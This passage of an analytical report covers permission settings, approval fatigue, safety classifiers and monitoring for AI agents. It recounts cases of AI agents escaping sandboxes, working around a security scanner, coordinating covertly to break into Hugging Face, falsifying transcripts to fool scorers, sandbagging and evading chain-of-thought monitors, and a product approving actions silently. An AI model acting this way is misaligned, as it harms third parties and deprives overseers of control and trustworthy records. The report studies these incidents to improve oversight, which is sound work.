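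Meta replied that its review had found no breach of its privacy rules. Robb says the company also promised to explain more clearly what the permission covers. Meta's finding and Robb's complaint can both be true, since Muse may have stayed within a permission that Robb gave without meaning to.

A message to a buyer can answer a question about the keyboard, accept a price, give out an address or claim that the seller is at home. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* reports that, according to Meta, Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending messages or making purchases. Robb's single click on "Allow Always" let Muse send all of these messages during the sale without asking. A setting that let Muse answer questions but made it ask before agreeing to a deal or disclosing an address would have served Robb better. To offer that setting, Meta would need software that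 can tell such messages apart.

### Twenty-one designs and five products

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 designs from 2024 to 2026 that let users set an agent's permissions. They sorted the designs by how the user states a policy, how the system derives working rules from it, and how it enforces those rules. Robb stated a policy by clicking, and the system apparently derived a rule that covered any message that followed the template.

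Twelve designs try to save the user effort. Six of these accept policies in ordinary language, and the others predict a policy from the request or from the user's past choices. Eleven designs use formal policies, which define exactly what the agent may do, in a notation that software can check. Twelve designs enforce policies deterministically, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same decision.

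None of the 21 designs fully combines low user effort, deterministic enforcement and formal policies. Of the designs that save effort, five also enforce their rules deterministically and two have formal policies, but none does both. AC4A comes close. It accepts ordinary language, but it lacks a complete formal definition and leaves enforcement to each tool's makers, who may use a model for it. PRUDENTIA also comes close, with formal policies, but it repeatedly asks the user to decide. PAuth, the payment system described earlier, wasn't in the survey but arguably comes closer than either, because a model translates the user's request into rules that ordinary software then enforces.

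The survey counts asking the user as deterministic enforcement. That overstates how consistent users are, because a tired user may well approve something they would have refused an hour earlier. Only six of the designs clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

Commercial products do better on that last point and worse on most others. In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner set up five of them with new accounts and tried each permission setting:

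| Product | Who decided | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | The user | They couldn't approve actions in advance or turn the prompts off |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nobody, for actions in its remote browser | It opened Gmail freely, though chat mode needed permission |
| Codex | The user, or a reviewing model if the user turned it on | The choice applied to every tool in the session |
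| Claude | The user, and sometimes a model | The model could approve a call without telling the user |
| Claude Cowork | The user | Old sessions kept their access to folders, with no setting to withdraw it |

The researchers set creating email drafts in Claude to "Needs approval", then asked it for an email. Claude created the draft without asking for approval, and in the browser's log the call was tagged as not requiring it. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

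A draft that the user asked for does little harm. But the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not choose to approve every draft personally. They also had no reason to suspect from the label that a model was making some of the decisions.

These results describe the products as they were between May and July 2026, and such products change often. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wasn't one of the five. It now uses a reviewing model by default on several subscription plans, largely because its users had stopped reading the approval prompts.

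### Evidence of approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times gradually stop looking closely at what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting work. The 3% figure alone doesn't prove inattention, because most requests may be reasonable. Fatigue also needn't explain the whole difference between the two rates, because plans probably contain more to disagree with.

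People's settings are stronger evidence. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of those rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without approval prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything. Because the reports cover only cases that went wrong, they can't show how often automatic approval causes trouble.

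Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people who build software how they deal with these prompts. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether they had the same habits. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

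About three quarters of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98.1% were relatively comfortable granting read-only access. Most said they would never let an agent see sensitive data (61.7%) or have full administrator rights (56.1%). These are volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of a lasting preference, since a user may have clicked "allow" 50 times out of habit or to meet a deadline.

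Institutions face the same shortage of attention. At a conference in Washington in October 2026, an official from Customs and Border Protection said a human always has to be in the loop, while an official from the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies had the resources to involve a person at every step, according to MeriTalk.

### Automatic review in Claude Code and Codex

By default, Claude Code originally asked before every file change and shell command. In auto mode, a classifier model checks each tool call for destructive actions, such as mass file deletion, before it runs, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The classifier has more than 20 default rules on what to block, including leaking data and weakening security. By default, it treats only the current code repository as trusted. Users can adjust these rules, and most of their own permission rules take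 effect before the classifier checks the call.

The classifier doesn't receive the results of tool calls, according to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*. Text on a hostile web page therefore can't reach it directly, much as data-flow rules keep untrusted text away from a planning model. But without those results, the classifier may be unable to tell whether a file the agent is trying to send contains harmless totals or private records.

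gu-log (2026), a site that summarised Anthropic's account in March 2026, gives these error rates:

| Test cases | Type of error | First stage alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Wrongly allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Wrongly allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The first stage stops too many calls, and the rest of the system then releases most of the harmless ones along with some harmful ones. The 17% comes from about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. A newer classifier may do better than the one Anthropic tested.

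A classifier that wrongly blocks only 0.4% of legitimate calls can still block more legitimate calls than ones that go too far. If 10 of 10,000 calls go too far, a classifier with the published error rates would stop about eight of them and miss two. It would also block about 40 legitimate calls, so about five out of six blocks would be mistakes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of one team's sessions included a block and presents this as a sign that the classifier is useful, but that is hard to tell without knowing how many of those blocks were correct.

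After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row or 20 in total, the harness asks the user. The second attempt is often what the user wants, but it can also do what the user meant to prevent by refusing. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new route respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify whether a refusal covers only one action, such as reading a password file, or any approach that needs the password.

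Codex's reviewing model was off by default when Michael and Roesner tried it, and users who turned it on could turn it off at any time. This is more open than Claude's silent approvals. But the setting covered the whole session, so users couldn't let the model approve file edits but approve outgoing emails themselves. Claude Code's error rates may not apply to Codex.

### Showing what an action will do

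A person or a classifier that sees one call at a time can miss a violation that takes several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine.

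Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
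| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the auditor example, the last screen displays a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, with links to the steps behind it. The user has to compare that statement with the original limit.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helped further. After adjustment, the difference from the full log was 7.9 points, but the data are also compatible with no benefit. When a violation depended on a sequence of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Outside an experiment, where unsafe requests are rare, people would probably pay less attention to any of these screens.

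To produce the statement, software has to track where each file came from. If the agent writes a new file z′ after reading z<sub>1</sub> to z<sub>k</sub>, the software assumes that

ancestry(z′) ⊇ ancestry(z<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(z<sub>k</sub>)

which means that the new file inherits every source behind the files the agent read, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. The software then compares the proposed action with the user's limits and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

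The same software can block actions without asking anybody. In tests with two small open models, blocking both violations and unknowns cut the number of attacked runs that ended in an unsafe action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer legitimate runs out of 120. But when the software had only partial records of what the agent had done, it blocked so many unknowns that the share of legitimate runs completed fell to 76.7%. Sending only the unknown cases to the user might be a better use of their attention. Hossain and colleagues propose this but didn't test it.

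### Rules about consequences

Users could also set rules for consequences in advance, so that one decision covers many tools. Yan compared this with two other designs in a study of 113 people who don't work in software. The participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were needed to carry out the user's requests, and seven went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

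The first group approved every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Rules by consequence |
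|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules gave the weakest protection, although only the difference from approving every action was still statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved most of what they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group, users had explicitly approved 133.

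Yan can't explain why this group approved more than the others. Some of the approvals may have been sensible. In the group asked to approve each action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. An action that goes beyond a request can still be welcome, so the percentages blocked don't measure safety alone. Participants in all three groups also reported feeling in control, regardless of what the assistant had done beyond their requests.

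In the second group, the model correctly referred every excessive action to the user, and users approved 46% of them. A more accurate reviewing model wouldn't have helped unless it could also refuse actions on the user's behalf.

### Asking only about what can't be undone

Since attention is scarce, it makes sense to save it for actions that would be hard to reverse. Roughly, a prompt is worth showing if

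k × p × L > c

where p is the chance that the user doesn't want the action, L is the loss if it runs anyway, k is the chance that the user would stop it when asked, and c is the cost of asking. L includes the time needed to undo the action and any harm that nobody can undo.

Suppose an agent edits a file that has a saved earlier version. If 1% of such edits are unwanted and restoring the file takes a minute, the average loss is 0.6 seconds per edit. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16.3 seconds to answer even the simplest prompt and stopped 45% of the unsafe requests. On those figures, asking would take about 16 seconds and save less than 0.3 seconds on average. It might also make the user less attentive to the next prompt, which would lower k. If an agent gives a stranger the user's home address, however, nobody can take the information back, so L is large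 enough to justify a prompt even if mistakes are rare.

Several writers favour some version of this approach. *Agentic AI needs an undo button*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, argues that the ease of recovery should determine how much autonomy companies give their agents. Salerno and colleagues want prompts to show whether and how an action can be rolled back. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, with a chance to undo the action afterwards. Robb could have stopped the sale during such a countdown only if he had been looking at his phone.

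Approval rules depend on classifying the action correctly first. Yan built a classifier that reads each tool's name, description and schema and assigns it a consequence. In a simulation with "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced missed blocks to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. It couldn't help with tools that the classifier confidently misclassified. In repeated runs on ten deliberately difficult tools, the classifier's action labels for five of them changed between runs.

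Classifying whole tools is too coarse, as it is for clicks. The software would have to classify each call. For Muse, that means reading each message, because the same tool can send "Yes, it's still available" or the seller's address.

Whether a label is correct can depend on circumstances. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a recent backup, the user knows about it and the agent can't delete the backup too. A developer who labels deletion as reversible for everyone will be wrong about a user whose backups have stopped working.

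## Monitoring what the model does through its tools

Actions that no rule, model or user reviews go ahead without approval, and some reviewed actions are approved by mistake. A monitor examines both kinds of action as they happen or afterwards. The monitor can be a person, a program that looks for fixed patterns, or another model, and it uses the agent's trajectory and any other records the developer keeps. A model that reviews actions for approval assesses one call at a time, whereas a monitor can wait until several calls together look wrong.

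### What each record leaves out

Suppose an agent pays a bill for its user by clicking a button on the supplier's website. Several records contain information about that click, but all of them are incomplete.

| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | A left click at (812, 640) | What the button does |
| Tool result | The program's reply, if it gives one | A false reply, or effects that come later |
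| Screenshot | The button, the amount and the payee | Anything off the screen, or between two screenshots |
| Interface text | The button's label and state | Content that appears only as a picture |
| Chain of thought | The model's stated reason for clicking | Reasons the model didn't write down |
| System and network logs | The connection, the time and the credential | What the agent was trying to do |

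Programs supply other software with a text description of the elements on the screen, called interface text. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (2026), a study of phone agents, notes that this text can include hidden or off-screen elements that nobody looking at the screen would notice. But the text leaves out some of what is on the screen, so a monitor that has only the text could miss an amount shown inside an image.

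Screenshots take up a lot of a model's input, and a long task can produce hundreds of them. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a study of web agents, notes that a model judging only the final screenshot misses important earlier steps, while one that receives every screenshot can exceed its input limit. The study's judge, WebJudge, scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance to the task and keeps the most relevant ones. This is a sensible way to check whether an agent finished its task, but it is less suitable for safety monitoring, because a screenshot of an unwanted action may have nothing to do with the task and so get a low score.

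A monitor can also inspect the computer itself. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), the judging model enters the environment after the agent has finished and checks the state of that environment, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. This would confirm that a payment went through, but it probably wouldn't reveal that the agent had read the user's private mail during the task, because reading often leaves no record.

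### Monitors with and without pictures

*MirrorGuard* (2026) tests fairly directly whether a guard for computer-use agents needs to see the screen. The researchers taught the same safety rules to two versions of their guard, one that looked at the screenshot and one that read a small vision model's description of it. In one comparison on the agent UI-TARS, the unsafe rate was 8.0% with the screenshot guard and 62.0% with the description guard. The gap shows how much a description can lose, though a stronger model might have written better ones.

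The results in *HazardArena* (2026) make a stronger case for text. It deals with robots, but its design is useful here because every dangerous scene has a safe twin that looks much like it. A judging model received the image, the text or both:

| Judge | Safe scenes wrongly flagged, text only | Safe scenes wrongly flagged, text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25% | 14% |

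Text alone was enough to catch most of the dangerous scenes, and adding the image roughly halved the false alarms. Both judges were unreliable when given only the image.

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared model judges with human experts on the trajectories of web agents. Judges given only screenshots were more often right when they marked a task as successful, while judges given only interface text identified more of the successes. No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge marked as successful had failed. For oversight, these errors are more worrying than missed successes, because a failed run marked as successful gives no reason for further checks. The judges date from early 2025, and newer models may well do better.

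In all three studies, pictures helped most with interpreting the text. A monitor for computer use should have both pictures and text if the developer can afford it, especially because the tool calls contain little beyond coordinates.

### Whether the reasoning matches what drove the answer

The chain of thought can show what an agent intends before it acts, more directly than any other record. But it's only useful to a monitor if it is at least partly connected to what drives the model's behaviour. When the model works with images, its chain of thought also has to match what they show.

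*Journey Before Destination* (2025) uses the term "visual faithfulness" for the second requirement, that the image supports each step that describes it. The study found that visual faithfulness corresponds only weakly to whether the final answer is right. A model can describe something that isn't in the photograph and still answer correctly, and a monitor that reads the reasoning without the photograph could not detect the false description.

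*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) treats a model's reasoning, including reasoning that calls a zoom tool, as a chain of text and visual steps leading to an answer. For the reasoning to be faithful, both kinds of step must causally influence the answer. A crop fails this test if the model would have given the same answer whatever the crop contained, even if the reasoning discusses it at length. In the earlier experiments with DeepEyesV2, the model's chart answers barely changed when researchers blanked the results of its code, which suggests that this kind of failure is fairly common.

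A monitor can work without a complete account of the model's thinking, however. If an agent writes that it is about to get around a restriction, the monitor can flag that even if the rest of the reasoning is vague. Researchers call this property monitorability. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

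Chain-of-thought monitoring has since become weaker in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected, and when they assigned it sabotage tasks, it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's description of a "substantial decrease".

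Forkast reports that control over the chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra, and presents this as an improvement. The increase is bad for monitoring, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request could also leave things out of it. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. Monitors may have to rely more on tool calls and their results.

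OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and its alignment tests suggest that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, however, some of that drop could come from reasoning that reveals less rather than from better behaviour.

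Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which passes information through the same network layers repeatedly so the model can do more work without writing it down. The experts quoted by Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. They expect other companies to take the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

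### False alarms when harm is rare

As with Claude Code's classifier, most of a monitor's alarms can be mistaken even if its error rates are low, and the problem grows as harm becomes rarer. Suppose agents carry out a million actions, of which 10 are harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

true alarms = 10 × 0.9 = 9<br>
false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

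Fewer than 1% of the alarms are genuine. If a person needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all takes about 84 hours, most of it spent on false alarms. Reviewers can develop approval fatigue, just as they do with permission prompts.

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove about 900 false alarms, while raising the catch rate to 100% would add one true alarm. The monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 111,000 if half of its alarms were to be genuine. At the 14% rate in *HazardArena*, it would raise 140,000 false alarms, although ordinary actions resemble dangerous ones much less often than that benchmark's matched scenes do.

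Judging whole tasks instead of single actions can reduce the number of false alarms. If the million actions belong to 5,000 tasks of 200 actions each, and the 10 harmful ones fall in different tasks, then one task in 500 contains harm, compared with one action in 100,000. A monitor that still caught nine of the 10 would raise only about 50 false alarms, even if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless tasks, ten times the earlier rate. Each alarm would take longer to check because somebody would have to read more of the record.

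### OpenAI's monitor for whole trajectories

A better reason to read whole sequences is that some harm, like the raw invoice rows sent to the auditor, can't be found in any single action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. When the sandbox blocked it, the model often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually gave up. In one test, it was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public project it was working on asked for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly on GitHub.

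In another case, a security scanner blocked the model while it was trying to recover other systems' private solutions. The model continued through a series of steps that each looked acceptable to the scanner. It said plainly, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was working around the block, so a monitor that read either could have caught the workaround.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that checks the trajectory as it grows for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited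 access, and by the time of publication several weeks had passed without a serious circumvention.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of situations or the share it caught, so the test is hard to evaluate. The replays were also imperfect because the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. It did no damage only because the computer was slow and the command timed out before it ran, so a rating of low severity seems lenient.

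### Stopping an action or finding it afterwards

A monitor that checks actions before they run can prevent harm. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) proposes a guardrail of this kind for computer-use agents. The main drawback is delay. The judges in *HazardArena* took between 1.2 and 3.0 seconds per check. At 3.0 seconds, checking every one of the 482 calls in Claude Opus 4.8's average OSWorld 2.0 task would add about 24 minutes. *HazardArena* avoids most of this delay by running the judge once and reusing the verdict for dozens of steps, which is safe only if little changes during those steps.

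A check before an action also has less information, because the tool hasn't returned a result and the agent's next steps are unknown. A monitor that runs while the agent works gets this information, but it may be too late to stop the action that reveals the agent's misbehavior. It can still stop later actions. After the task, investigators can take as long as they need and compare many agents, but they can only repair the damage and prevent it from happening again.

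For a monitor that doesn't block actions in advance, the time available to an errant agent is roughly

exposure = time until the alert + time from the alert to the shutdown

Developers tend to quote the second term. In two incidents from July 2026, the first was much longer.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, and from there they reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

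*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer. One agent coordinated much of this work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments from it, directly or through other agents. Someone reading a single trajectory would have seen an agent taking a request from an unfamiliar agent and reporting back. Investigators could see the division of labour only when they combined the messages from many agents.

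Still, single trajectories contained plenty of warning signs. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" A monitor could have seen that this agent, which was meant to be isolated, was talking to others without understanding the whole operation.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that conventional security monitoring raised the alarm twice before the break-in. On 27 June, a tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the improvised message board, but advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after the package store crashed, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the store, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, but agents were on the internet by the next day.

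The alert that led to a shutdown came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, just over eight days after agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI began stopping the active runs at 17:37. In the intervening five and a half hours, agents stole more credentials and read 956 secrets from an OpenAI system that stores passwords and keys. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

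Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model sorting through its security alerts helped link the signals that exposed the intrusion. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they got in. Hugging Face couldn't see the agents' reasoning and didn't know which model was behind the attack.

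Before this, OpenAI monitored chains of thought mostly in its staff's everyday coding and much less in research tests. It now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If the teams it pages for a severe alert can't prove the alert false within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. This rule might have made more difference in June than a better detector, because staff had already found the message board and needed a reason to stop.

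OpenAI also claims that its current monitor would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned. But OpenAI made the claim after studying this incident, and the independent investigation's scope did not include checking the claims in OpenAI's report. Paging the team would also have achieved little if the people on duty had again decided to let the test run.

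### The UK institute's 122 runs

Later that month, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it.

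On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team was alerted to unusual data leaving a test machine. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so it went unnoticed for up to three days.

| | Hugging Face incident | AISI's runs |
|---|---|---|
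| Start of the activity | 11 July, entry into production systems | 25 July, first unsanctioned action |
| Alert that led to the shutdown | 19 July, unusual use of internal identity systems | 28 July, unusual data transfers |
| Delay before that alert | About 8 days | Up to 3 days |
| Delay after it | 5.5 hours until OpenAI began stopping runs | All runs stopped within an hour |
| Outsiders who noticed | Hugging Face's security team | The project's maintainer |

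General network and system monitoring caught both incidents, and neither organisation was using a monitor built to follow these agents as they worked. AISI acknowledges that such a monitor could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and is introducing one. Both incidents were still detected sooner than the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover.

One of AISI's agents also posted public messages offering to collaborate and explained how to reuse the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and followed these instructions. A monitor that starts afresh with each run would have had no record of where those accounts came from.

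### What an audit record must hold

After the alert, AISI needed hours and days to establish what had happened in the other runs, using automated scans of the transcripts and expert review. How well such an investigation goes depends on what the developer saved beforehand. To reconstruct the payment in the earlier example, an investigator would need:

- the model's version and settings, and everything in its input, including the screenshot it had when it clicked
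- the exact call, its arguments and the time
- the particular agent that made the call, the credential it used and the user it was working for
- any approval or monitor's verdict, with the reason
- the result, and the state of the account afterwards
- the messages and files that the agent exchanged with other agents

*HazardArena* keeps a compact log of each decision by its safety judge, recording the task, whether the scene is the safe or unsafe version, the step, the verdict, a risk score and the reason. This is enough to replay decisions because the benchmark's scenes never change. A live web page may look different an hour later, so the log also needs an image of the page.

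The record has to contain what the model actually produced. If only the inputs are saved, the model may do something different when it is run on them again, as it sometimes did in OpenAI's replays.

Shared credentials also make it harder to trace logged actions to a single agent. Many of OpenAI's research agents used the same credential for the package store, so a store log entry with that credential could have come from any of them. If each agent has its own short-lived credential, investigators can tell the agents apart, and staff can cut one off without stopping the rest.

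The agent must not be able to alter the record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, apparently to deceive the automated scorer rather than the human staff. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. Either way, the safest log is one written by software outside the sandbox. Investigators can compare it with the agent's own transcript and the records of the services it contacted.

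Records this detailed are sensitive because they can contain passwords, private messages and images of the user's screen. A developer has to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them. Deleting them after a week would have destroyed much of the evidence in the Hugging Face case before OpenAI knew it was involved.

### Models that watch other models

People can't read this much material. Hugging Face used models to help examine more than 17,000 recorded events, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI has used models to review millions of past runs. It now also monitors all outside customers' use of Astra with tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

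The first models Hugging Face tried were no help because their providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. Organisations that expect to use a model this way should find out before an incident whether it will respond to such requests.

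The more fundamental concern is that a monitor may make the same mistakes as the agent. If the agent misreads a number with probability p, the error goes unnoticed with probability

p × P(monitor misses it | agent misread it)

Suppose the agent and the monitor each misread 2% of labels. If their mistakes are unrelated, both misread the same label in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of cases, or 4 in 10,000. If the monitor also misreads half of the labels the agent misreads, this rises to 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%, or 100 in 10,000. Some overlap is likely because most vision models have difficulty with blurred or partly covered labels, and there is probably more overlap when both models come from the same family.

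Models may also favour text that a model wrote. *An Illusion of Progress?* mentions this bias but describes it as less of a problem for WebJudge, which mainly judges screenshots of web pages. A monitor that relies on the agent's reasoning doesn't have that protection. Hostile text that misleads the agent may also mislead a monitor that reads the same web page.

Developers can reduce the overlap by using a monitor from another company, or by giving it evidence that the agent didn't have, such as network logs or the final state of the account. They can also use simple programs that don't depend on any model's judgement, such as one that raises an alert whenever a supposedly isolated machine contacts the internet. Developers could also concentrate their most expensive monitoring on the tasks where trouble is most likely. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks,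 or 22%, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

It is hard to find out how much a monitor misses. In the earlier example, one harmful action remains among almost a million that raised no alarm. A reviewer who checked 10,000 of these at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Developers therefore test monitors on staged misbehaviour or past incidents, as OpenAI did with its replays. The resulting catch rates apply mainly to kinds of misbehaviour the developers already know about.
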